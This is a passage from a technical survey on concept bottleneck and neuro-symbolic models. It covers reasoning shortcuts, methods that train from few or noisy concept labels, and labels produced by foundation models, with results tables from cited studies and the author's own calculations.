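When cues are correlated, it matters which examples are labelled. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that learns "cow" from Swiss photographs and associates it with mountains. If zebra crossings and pedestrians are either both present or both absent in 98% of scenes, annotators need to label 149 random scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one where only one of the two appears (own arithmetic). A network may still treat a single such scene as noise.

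Some datasets contain no exceptions. In the bird photographs that Margeloiu and colleagues used, every bird of a species has the same concept labels. Any feature that identifies the species therefore predicts the label for leg colour, and no number of these labels can force the model to use the legs (own inference). Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of the images affected the leg-colour output, and the legs didn't stand out in either joint or independent models. They caution that the mapping methods may be unreliable for such models.

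Rounding a concept's output to 0 or 1 doesn't help with a swap or a cue, because a detector of zebra crossings still detects zebra crossings after rounding. Separating the factors first, as Fokkema and colleagues propose, can help with cues and extra information, provided the method can separate pedestrians from crossings in the unlabelled data.

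## Training methods that work from a few concept labels

In theory, labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough to determine every digit in MNIST-EvenOdd, but DeepProbLog still misclassified nearly all the digits after training with those labels. To make better use of a few labels, a training method has to extend them to unlabelled images, which requires a further assumption. The table lists four approaches. "Features" are the numbers a network computes from an image.

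| Approach | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Compares each image with the average labelled example of each concept value | Images that share a concept value have similar features |
| Object-centric model | Rebuilds every image from descriptions of its objects, and labels a small share | Descriptions that help rebuild an object also help identify its concepts |
| Soft ontology priors | Replaces some labels with general statements about the concepts | The statements are mostly true, and the shortcuts violate them |
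| Neighbour labels | Copies labels to similar unlabelled images | Similar images share concepts |

### Labelled examples as anchors

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build the labelled examples into the extractor. A network f turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), which can be pictured as a point in space. For each concept value v, such as the digit 4, the method averages the points of its labelled examples. This average, m_v, is the prototype for that value. The closer an image lies to a prototype, the more probable that value becomes:

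P(v | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_v‖²) / Σ_w exp(−‖f(x) − m_w‖²),

where the sum covers all possible values w. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4, 3 from the prototype for 9, and much more from the rest, it is a 4 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88 (own example).

The inference layer then uses these probabilities in the normal way. The training loss has two parts. The first penalises the network for giving the wrong value to any labelled examples left out of the average. The second is the usual rule-based loss on examples that have only task labels. The method recomputes the prototypes as the network changes.

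This makes a shortcut harder to learn. Suppose the rule-based loss pushes images of 4s towards the prototype for 5. The labelled 4s look like the other 4s, so they tend to move too, and the prototype for 4 moves with them. To classify 4s as 5s, the network would have to separate the labelled 4s from the unlabelled ones.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that the rule-based loss moves an image relative to each prototype in proportion to the probability the model already gives that prototype's value. A distant prototype therefore has little influence, even if its value would satisfy the rule. A standard linear layer followed by a softmax produces an update of the same form, with the layer's weights in place of the prototypes, although they present this behaviour as a difference from ordinary networks. In the formula above, the term ‖f(x)‖² is the same for every value and cancels, which leaves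 such a layer (own derivation). The advantage must therefore come from tying the prototypes to labelled images.

### How rsbench scores concepts

The tests used three tasks from rsbench, the benchmark collection that supplied the earlier shortcut counts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) designed it to score concepts separately from answers (*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*). Rsbench reports an F1 score for each, averaged so that rare values count as much as common ones.

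Accuracy would be misleading on a dataset such as BDD-OIA, where the average concept is present in only about 12% of training images. An extractor that always output "absent" would be right about 88% of the time without detecting anything (my calculation, from counts in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's paper).

A third measure, concept collapse, is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept values or combinations in the test and p is how many of them the model ever outputs. In the driving task, the merged extractor outputs two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped extractor outputs all four, so its collapse is 0. The measure therefore detects mergers but not swaps (own example).

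The suite also includes countrss, a program that counts candidate meanings before training. For the parity of three bits, it finds 24, which matches the count in the earlier table for outputs that each read one bit. With only one training example, the count rises to 192.

The table compares DeepProbLog, trained on task labels alone, with concept bottleneck models also trained on some concept labels. SDD-OIA is a synthetic version of the driving dataset.

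| Task and model | Examples with concept labels | F1, answers | F1, concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, bottleneck | 100 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic, bottleneck | 20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA, bottleneck | about 700 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

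The 100 labelled examples for MNIST-EvenOdd covered only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. A model that learned those four digits and misclassified the other six would get a concept score of roughly 0.44.

Bortolotti and colleagues also used SDD-OIA to test the ambulance scenario described earlier, where DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

### One labelled image per concept value

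For MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one random image of each digit, ten in total. For Kand-Logic, which uses the Kandinsky patterns, they labelled nine objects, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. For BDD-OIA, they used 126 images with all 21 concepts labelled, which makes 2,646 individual labels (own arithmetic).

They compared prototypes with models trained only on task labels and with models pretrained on the same labelled images. For the two synthetic tasks, this pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. The table gives concept F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

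| Task and method | Task labels only | With pretraining | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
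| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, no other use of the ten labels worked with all three methods. Training on the labelled images again before every round of rule-based training gave a score of 0.94 with the Semantic Loss but only 0.19 with Logic Tensor Networks. The earlier combination of the entropy term and labels on every 4 and 9 scored 0.96 with DeepProbLog and 0.98 with Logic Tensor Networks, but 0.31 with the Semantic Loss. It also requires about 3,360 labelled digits if all training pairs are equally common (own arithmetic).

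Ten labelled digits are still more than the theory requires, because they cover every digit and leave none to be worked out from the sums. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested whether the rule could make up for missing labels by removing all the labels for some values. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one value unlabelled, and to 0.42 with two. A third shape should follow by elimination once the other two are labelled, but the method starts the missing prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones, and training often fails to move it to the right place.

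Pretraining did almost as well as prototypes on the Kand-Logic concepts. A detector had already cut the objects out of the images, and separate extractors handled shape and colour, so the design had removed much of the ambiguity. Prototypes improved the answers more, raising DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.99.

The BDD-OIA result is weak, since the score of 0.16 has a standard deviation of 0.15 and accuracy on the actions fell from about 0.76 to 0.63. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used more of the available concepts, but it did not identify them reliably. The baseline of 0.08 is far below the 39.4 out of 100 that DeepProbLog reached without concept labels in the 2023 experiment, though that experiment used a different set-up.

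Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theory assumes that all images of a value lie closest to the same prototype, and that different values have different prototypes. One label per value is then enough. If only one 4 is labelled, the prototype for 4 is that image's own point. The image lies closest to that prototype, so by assumption every other 4 does too (own derivation). The theory doesn't show that training will produce features that satisfy this assumption. Training seems to have done so on the digits, but not on the street scenes.

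### A model trained with 1% of the labels

In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) tested how far concept accuracy falls as labels become scarcer. Their network divides a scene into up to ten slots, each intended for one object, and describes each slot with separate groups of numbers for shape, colour, size, material and position. It learns to rebuild all the training images from these descriptions. For the labelled images, an algorithm matches the slots to the objects, and the network also learns to predict each object's true concepts.

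The main tests used CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with simple objects. The table shows the percentage of correct values, averaged over five runs.

| Share of images with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 44.5 |
| 15% | 97.4 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| 25% | 97.5 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 |

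One per cent of this dataset is 700 images. Each image can contain up to ten objects with four properties each, so annotators may have to supply up to 28,000 concept labels, plus positions (my calculation).

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a network learns structural properties easily but needs more data for surface properties. Material doesn't fit this explanation, because it is a surface property and did better than shape. The number of possible values probably accounts for some of the difference, though colour did worst even allowing for that. CLEVR has two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours, so a random guess is right half the time for size or material but one time in eight for colour.

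Tiwari and colleagues then gave the predicted concepts to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. With 1% of the labels, Popper could find the rule "contains a yellow sphere". With that many, it ran out of time on "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which it could learn with around 25%. It failed to learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% of the labels but succeeded with 75%.

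Small errors compound when a rule needs several concepts. The second rule depends on the size, colour and shape of two objects, which makes six values. If errors are independent, all six are right in about 2% of cases when training uses 1% of the labels, and in about 45% of cases when it uses 25% (own arithmetic).

In another test, Popper had a perfect F1 score on three rules even though the perception model got only 78.7% of colours right. Tiwari and colleagues describe this as complete resilience to noise. But the score probably measures the rules Popper found, not the answers those rules give on new images, because a correct rule applied to wrong colours would sometimes give wrong answers (own inference).

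The same problem appeared with photographs of skin lesions. The rule "melanoma on the back" requires both the diagnosis and the body part. With 1% of the labels, the concept extractor identified the diagnosis in 68% of cases and the body part in 21%, and the rule learners scored close to zero. The rule learners scored almost 1 when given the true concepts, so the failure came from the concept extractor.

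### General knowledge in place of labels

Developers often know something about the concepts before anyone labels an image, for instance that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An ontology is a list of such statements, called axioms. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use axioms to favour some of the concept vectors that fit a task label over others. Each concept vector c gets a weight

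w(c) = exp(−β × total penalty for the axioms that c violates),

where β controls the strength of the axioms. Let Z_all be the extractor's probability for each vector times its weight, added up over all vectors, and let Z_y be the same sum over only those vectors that imply the correct answer y. Training maximises Z_y/Z_all.

An axiom helps only if the right and wrong meanings violate it to different degrees. In the driving task, a penalty for scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian wouldn't distinguish the correct extractor from the swapped one, because swapping the two concepts would leave the penalty unchanged (own example).

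Song and Hoehndorf tested this on MNIST-Add, the task of adding two digits. The sum is the same in either order, so an extractor that sees both images can output 3 and 1 for 1 and 3 and still get the sum right. Song and Hoehndorf added an axiom that penalises putting the larger digit first, and made this prior true by sorting every pair so that the smaller digit came first.

They trained ten models per method and scored the concepts in two ways. The raw score uses the extractor's own output. The structured score uses the most probable digit pair given that output, the axioms and the model's predicted sum.

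| Method | Raw F1 | Structured F1 | Runs with structured F1 above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0 of 10 |
| Axioms as strict constraints | 0.267 | 0.257 | 0 of 10 |
| Soft axioms | 0.498 | 0.915 | 9 of 10 |

Anyone who reuses the extractor in a new task, without the sum or the order to correct its output, would get the weaker concepts, which scored 0.498 rather than 0.915. Without the ordering axiom, the raw score fell to 0.260, close to the 0.222 that the model reached with no axioms.

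Concept labels did better, raising the raw score from 0.211 to 0.895 in a separate test without the ordering axiom. Song and Hoehndorf varied the weight of these labels in training but not their number, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the axiom could replace. An extractor that read each digit separately would have needed neither the labels nor the axiom, because the sums alone would determine every digit (own derivation).

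In the theory, soft axioms are also weaker than concept labels, because they can steer training away from a shortcut but don't rule it out. Song and Hoehndorf prove that the weights penalise a shortcut according to how much it violates the axioms. But once the extractor puts all its probability on one vector with the right answer, Z_y equals Z_all and the fit is perfect, no matter which axioms that vector violates.

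Soft axioms tolerate some mistakes. If errors in the axioms change each vector's penalty by at most ε, they change its log probability under the axioms by at most 2βε. A strict constraint has no such limit, because one wrong axiom can exclude a scene that really occurs. In the experiments, randomly deleting axioms caused a gradual decline, but a false axiom chosen to favour a shortcut still misled the model.

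On a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, the soft axioms raised the concept score from 0.332 to 0.362. Full concept labels gave 0.456, so the axioms closed about a quarter of the gap (own arithmetic). Choosing the axioms also required concept labels, because the researchers kept only axioms that real labels violated less than 5% of the time. For the original 21 concepts, they found no axioms that the labels supported.

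### Copying labels to similar images

Semi-supervised concept bottleneck models learn from many images with task labels, only a few of which also have concept labels. For each image without concept labels, the method in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) finds the most similar images that have them and uses their concepts as a provisional label, called a pseudo-label. It also compares the model's representation of each concept with the image to produce a heatmap, and derives a second label from the heatmap. Training penalises disagreement between the two labels.

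Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, adapt the approach to medical images. In their version, closer neighbours count for more. If an image's K nearest labelled neighbours lie at distances d₁, …, d_K and have concept labels c₁, …, c_K, its pseudo-label is

(c₁/d₁ + … + c_K/d_K) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/d_K).

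Suppose the nearest neighbour, at distance 1, shows a sign of disease, and two others, at distances 2 and 4, don't. The pseudo-label for that sign is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57 (own example).

The earlier method measured similarity with features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Yang and colleagues argue that these features produce poor pseudo-labels for clinical images. They instead learn features from the medical images and combine information from similar regions within each image before looking for neighbours. They report better concepts and diagnoses than existing methods on ultrasound images of the placenta and breast. They also report that results on skin images support their method.

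### When similar images have different concepts

Prototypes and neighbour labels both depend on features that reflect the concept, but general-purpose features may instead reflect whatever dominates the image. Two frames from the same street can be almost identical except for a distant pedestrian, so a method that compares whole frames would copy the wrong label from one to the other (own example).

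Features learned for the task can fail in a different way. Scenes with a red light and scenes with a pedestrian both require a stop, so training on task labels may give them similar features. A pedestrian scene could then receive the label "red light" from a similar labelled scene, which would reinforce the shortcut the labels were supposed to remove (own example).

Rare concepts can get low pseudo-labels even when the features are good. If a concept appears in 1% of images and a developer labels 100 at random, on average only one labelled image will show it. If a new image with the concept has five equally close labelled neighbours, and only that one shows the concept, its pseudo-label is 0.2 (own arithmetic).

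Some labels also depend on more than appearance. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two BDD-OIA frames with pedestrians crossing the road. The annotators marked the pedestrians as present in the frame where they caused the car to stop, but not in the one where a red light was also a reason to stop. Features that place similar pedestrians close together can't reproduce both labels.

Similarity may not carry over to a new setting either. When Tiwari and colleagues moved a model from CLEVR's plain objects to textured ones and trained it further, it identified 91% of shapes but only 22% of colours. A model moved in the opposite direction reached about 90% on all concepts.

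Developers can test the assumption without collecting more labels. They can hide the labels of one labelled image at a time, predict its concepts from the other labelled images, and compute an F1 score for each concept (own suggestion). A low score suggests that copying labels for that concept is unreliable. The test needs at least two labelled examples of every value, so it wouldn't have worked for the ten labelled digits in MNIST-EvenOdd.

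## When concept labels are wrong

The label counts so far assume that annotators make no mistakes, so that one label on the right example rules out a wrong meaning. But a wrong label can rule out the correct meaning. If an annotator marks a red light on an empty road as (0, 1), the swapped extractor fits the label and the correct extractor doesn't. A developer who expects mistakes has to collect several labels and keep the meaning that agrees with most of them. This works when mistakes are random, because correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones, but it fails when annotators tend to make the same mistake.

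### Outvoting random mistakes

Suppose annotators label one yes/no concept and get each label wrong with probability η < 1/2, independently of the others. A label is informative about a rival meaning if the rival and the correct meaning give the labelled example different values. A correct informative label matches the correct meaning, and a wrong one matches the rival. The rival can therefore fit the labels at least as well as the correct meaning only if at least half of the n informative labels are wrong.

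On average, a share η of the labels is wrong, so this share would have to exceed its average by 1/2 − η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability at no more than e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2). With k rivals, the chance that any of them draws level is at most k times as large. It stays below δ if the number of informative labels for each rival satisfies

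n ≥ 2 ln(k/δ) / (1 − 2η)²

(own derivation). The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence. For one rival, it also gives the exact number from the binomial distribution (own arithmetic).

| Error rate η | Bound, one rival | Exact, one rival | Bound, 1,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 17 | 124 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 67 | 496 |

The error rate affects the bound more than the number of rivals does. Doubling the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the bound by nine, while raising the number of rivals from one to a thousand slightly more than triples it.

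If annotators label random examples, most labels may not be informative. Let ρ be the share of examples on which a rival is wrong. Each label then supports the correct meaning with probability ρ(1 − η), supports the rival with probability ρη, and otherwise has no effect. Bounding the chance that the rival gets at least as much support gives

n ≥ ln(k/δ) / [ρ(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))],

which becomes the earlier noiseless bound when η is zero (own derivation). In the driving example where 1% of scenes contain exactly one hazard, the 300 random labels for that single shortcut become about 1,500 at an error rate of 0.2 and about 14,800 at 0.4, if annotators label only the red light.

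Both formulas hold only if labeling mistakes are independent. Suppose one annotator in five has misread the instructions and reverses every label. A thousand labels from one annotator then have a 20% chance of supporting the wrong meaning, the same as a single label. In that case, the table's 17 is the number of annotators needed, however many scenes each one labels (own example).

### When annotators share a mistake

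If annotators who see a single hazard record the wrong one with probability 0.6, the swapped extractor wins 60% of the time with one labelled scene, about 85% with 25 such scenes, and about 98% with 101 (own arithmetic). The earlier inequality now applies to the wrong meaning instead of the correct one, so additional labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong meaning.

The overall error rate can be low even when most of the informative examples are mislabeled. If 1% of scenes have exactly one hazard, and annotators mislabel 60% of those but get all the others right, only 0.6% of all scenes have wrong labels. A supervisor who checked 100 random scenes would find no mistakes 55% of the time (own arithmetic). The formula should therefore use the error rate on the informative examples, not the overall rate.

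Concept labels from people who don't confuse the two hazards can correct the error. Task labels from a rule that treats the hazards differently, such as a record of when an ambulance should cross a red light, can also correct it. Task labels from the original driving rule can't, because both extractors make the car stop.

### Random noise in bird and animal labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of random mistakes in concept labels on two image datasets. CUB, the set of bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' experiments, covers 200 species, and AwA2 covers 50 kinds of animal and has 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained the extractor and the inference layer separately. The table shows the percentage of correct values on test images.

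| Labels flipped | CUB concepts | CUB species | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

Wrong species labels lowered accuracy much less than wrong concept labels did. Flipping the concept labels alone lowered it almost as much as corrupting both kinds of label. Park and colleagues also tried mixing up the labels of related concepts, such as different wing colours, with broadly similar results.

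On CUB, an 11-point drop in concept accuracy eliminated nearly all the species accuracy, because the errors fell on the concepts that mattered most. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in the group that lost more than average.

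Rarity probably explains much of the vulnerability. If a concept is present in 5% of images and 40% of labels are wrong, 3% of images are correctly labeled "present" and 38% are wrongly labeled "present", so fewer than one in thirteen "present" labels are correct (own arithmetic). Park and colleagues also suggest that noise drowns out rare concepts.

These losses are much larger than the voting argument implies. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, all with the same concept labels before the noise is added. With 20% of labels flipped, a majority vote over those 30 labels would be wrong only about once in 4,000 cases. At 40%, it would be wrong up to 18% of the time (own arithmetic). So at 20%, the labels still contained almost all the information that the model failed to learn. The formula describes a learner that counts votes over examples known to be alike, but a neural network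 trained one image at a time can instead memorise individual mistakes.

Correcting the concepts at test time didn't fully repair the damage either. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds. The model trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%, which is worse than the clean model's result without corrections. Its inference layer had also learned from the noisy labels, so it applied a faulty rule to the correct concepts (own inference).

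Joint training hides the damage that wrong labels do to a model's concepts, because the model's answers suffer less. With 40% noise, jointly trained models still identified 50.1% of the birds and 81.7% of the animals, but their concept accuracy was only about 57% on both datasets, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A developer who monitored only the answers on AwA2 would see accuracy fall about seven points from the clean model's 88.8% and could miss that the concepts had become almost useless.

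### How far the remedies help

Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CUB, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% noise, from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% noise, and from 74.3% to 79.0% with no added noise. Since it also helped without added noise, most of the benefit seems to come from a generally better model rather than a specific defence against wrong labels. Park and colleagues report that it consistently beat two other remedies, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy, but in their results with 30% noise, symmetric cross-entropy reached 27.0% species accuracy and sharpness-aware minimisation reached 26.6%.

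The other remedy is for a person to correct the model's most uncertain concepts at test time. With 20% noise and ordinary training, five such corrections per image raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, and ten raised it to 82.0%. Ten randomly chosen corrections raised it to only 62.1%. With 40% noise, accuracy was only 10.7% even after ten corrections chosen by uncertainty.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the model towards each annotated value with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that value. The paper's method samples a value from the model's prediction and updates the model only if the sample differs from the label. This happens with probability 1 − p, so the average pull is (1 − p)².

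The weaker pull makes the model less confident. If 20% of the labels on otherwise identical images are wrong, the model learns to give the correct value a probability of 0.8 with cross-entropy and 0.67 with the new loss (own derivation), so it still predicts the correct value with either loss.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, less under their loss than under cross-entropy. This is weak support for their method on its own, because halving the cross-entropy loss would have the same effect. Their loss also shrinks the gradient from labels that match the model's predictions by more than the gradient from labels that don't, and wrong labels are more likely to be among those that don't match (own observation). The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

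In one of these experiments, the researchers altered labels within groups of related concepts, as if an annotator had recorded brown wings instead of red. They trained both stages jointly on CUB. Concept scores are AUCs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Groups altered | Species, cross-entropy | Concepts, cross-entropy | Species, new loss | Concepts, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
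| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 79.6% | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 79.3% | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 78.4% | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 78.0% | 0.695 |

Without added noise, training with the new loss gave scores of 80.0% on species and 0.952 on concepts. At the highest noise level, the species score was only two points lower, but the concept score lost more than half of its advantage over guessing (own arithmetic). The new loss therefore protects the species predictions much better than it protects the meanings of the concepts.

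Penaloza and colleagues also varied the noise according to the confidence of CUB's annotators, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest confidence rating and 40% of those with the lowest. The new loss raised the concept score from 0.876 to 0.913 and species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%.

### Mistakes by people and by copying

Annotators make mistakes even on simple questions. Penaloza and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luccioni and Rolnick, which found that 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set had the wrong label, and that in some classes more than 90% did. Penaloza and colleagues expect more errors in concept labels, since each image may need a hundred of them. When 90% of the labels in a class are wrong, the error is clearly systematic, because a majority vote over the class's images would give the wrong answer.

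Training can also make a correct label wrong. Developers often crop images at random to add variety, and a crop may cut out the pedestrian but leave the label "pedestrian present" unchanged. Cropping can't add a pedestrian, so these errors are all false positives, and they lead a network to predict pedestrians in scenes that don't show any (own example).

Copying labels from a class to all its images, as in CUB, takes little work, and choosing the copied value by a vote over many photographs removes most random mistakes. But it can create systematic ones. Suppose that 60% of the photographs of a species show males with a red breast, and the rest show females without one. The vote labels every bird "red breast", which is wrong for all the females. Yet the females are the only birds of that species that could teach the model the difference between "has a red breast" and "belongs to this species".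 Because their labels are all wrong, more photographs would only strengthen the meaning "belongs to this species" (own example).

Test labels copied in the same way contain the same mistakes, so a model that only recognises the species can still get a perfect concept score. Penaloza and colleagues caution that the images in both CUB and AwA2 may not match their concept labels. Concept accuracy on these datasets therefore measures agreement with the copied labels. High scores, such as the 96.5% on CUB before Park and colleagues added noise, may overstate how well the model identifies the concepts visible in each image.

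### Labels from foundation models

A foundation model, trained on a very large and varied dataset, can label images at little cost. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 CUB concepts applied to each species. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a concept bottleneck model trained on them identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels.

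Randomly flipping 30% of the labels cut accuracy to 23.3%. ChatGPT's labels reduced accuracy far less, probably because they were the same for every bird of a species, and a learned inference layer can compensate for such consistent errors (own inference). Systematic errors can therefore reduce accuracy less than random ones while distorting the concepts' meanings more.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares the datasets' own labels with labels from three models that process both images and text. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. Each cell gives precision, roughly the share of assigned values that are right, followed by recall, the share of true values that the model finds.

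| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Shapes3d had the worst labels of the three datasets, even though it looks the easiest to a person. The models' training data almost certainly included ordinary colours and shapes, so the researchers suspect the problem is that Shapes3d's artificial images are unlike that data. A developer can't infer label quality from how simple the concepts seem, or from results on another dataset.

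The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. On CUB, labels from Grounding DINO gave a concept AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the dataset's own labels. On Shapes3d, a model that learned from CLIP had an F1 score of 0.96 on the answers but a concept AUC of 0.31, while a model trained on the true labels scored 0.99 on both. Taken at face value, an AUC below 0.5 means the concept score is usually higher when the concept is absent, which is a systematic error rather than a lack of information.

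Bongard problems also test whether foundation models recognise visual concepts. Each problem shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the concept that separates the two sides. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave 100 of these problems to eight models. OpenAI's o1 solved 43, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31 and GPT-4o solved 25. When they could choose from ten possible answers, they solved 91, 80 and 68. The researchers also told the models which two concepts to look for and asked which one applied to each drawing, a task much closer to labelling. The models still often failed, though some of the concepts were as basic as which way a spiral turns.

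Newer systems do better on these puzzles. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) combines descriptions in language with computer code and reports exceeding average human accuracy, for the first time as far as its authors know. This result doesn't give an error rate for concept labels, because solving a puzzle from twelve clear drawings is a different task from labelling thousands of street scenes. The error rates measured with CLIP, LLaVA and ChatGPT are also a poor guide to current models, so a developer has to measure the chosen model's error rate on a sample of carefully labelled images from the task itself.

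That sample has to include the scenes where the rival meanings differ. Asking the same model about an image several times won't reveal a mistake it makes every time, and different models may share mistakes because they learned from similar data.

### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

In the formula for informative labels, a label's worth is proportional to (1 − 2η)². If careful annotators are wrong 5% of the time, one of their labels is worth about two with a 20% error rate, or 20 with a 40% error rate. But the formula undervalues careful labels, because it is least accurate when mistakes are rare. In the exact calculation for one rival, reaching 95% confidence takes one careful label, 7 labels with a 20% error rate, or 67 with a 40% error rate. With many rivals, one careful label is worth about 3.7 or 41 of these noisier labels, respectively (own derivation). Labels with a 20% error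 rate can therefore be good value if they cost a tenth as much as careful ones. At a 40% error rate, they would have to be almost free. If most of the informative labels are wrong, they aren't worth buying at any price.

These ratios assume that training makes good use of every label, and the CUB experiments give reason to doubt that. A developer can reduce label errors by collecting several labels for each image and taking the majority before training. If three people label an image independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five people, this falls to 5.8% (own arithmetic). In the CUB experiments, species accuracy was seven points higher with 10% noise than with 20%. Park et al. and Penaloza et al. varied the error rate but not the number of labels, so their results don't show whether collecting more images with noisy labels would have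 recovered the lost accuracy.

Cheap labels can also help choose which scenes an expert should label carefully. Suppose a developer has 1,000 street scenes in which the car should stop, of which 100 contain either a red light or a pedestrian and 900 contain both. Cheap labels with a 10% error rate on each concept would mark about 244 scenes as having only one hazard, and 82 of those marks would be right. An expert who labelled only the marked scenes would find an informative one after labelling three on average, instead of ten (own arithmetic). This works even if the cheap annotators always swap the two concepts, because they would still mark the same scenes.

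## When some concept labels are missing

Concept labels can all be correct but incomplete. Annotators may have labelled only some of the concepts, or only some combinations of them, or the list of concepts may lack one that the task depends on. More labels of the same kind don't always help, so a developer needs to know what is missing before paying for more.

### Labels for only some of the concepts

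Suppose annotators label red lights and ignore pedestrians. Bortolotti and colleagues express the effect of partial labels as a condition on the map α, which they take from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. If α_i(g) is the extractor's value for concept i when the true concept vector is g, the labels require

α_i(g) = g_i for every labelled concept i and every labelled combination g.

They put no condition on the other concepts or the other combinations. There, α only has to produce the right answer.

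The table shows this for the driving task when annotators label the red light in all four scenes (own arithmetic). In each vector, the red light comes first and the pedestrian second.

| True scene | Outputs that fit the task label | Outputs that also fit the red-light label |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
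| (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |

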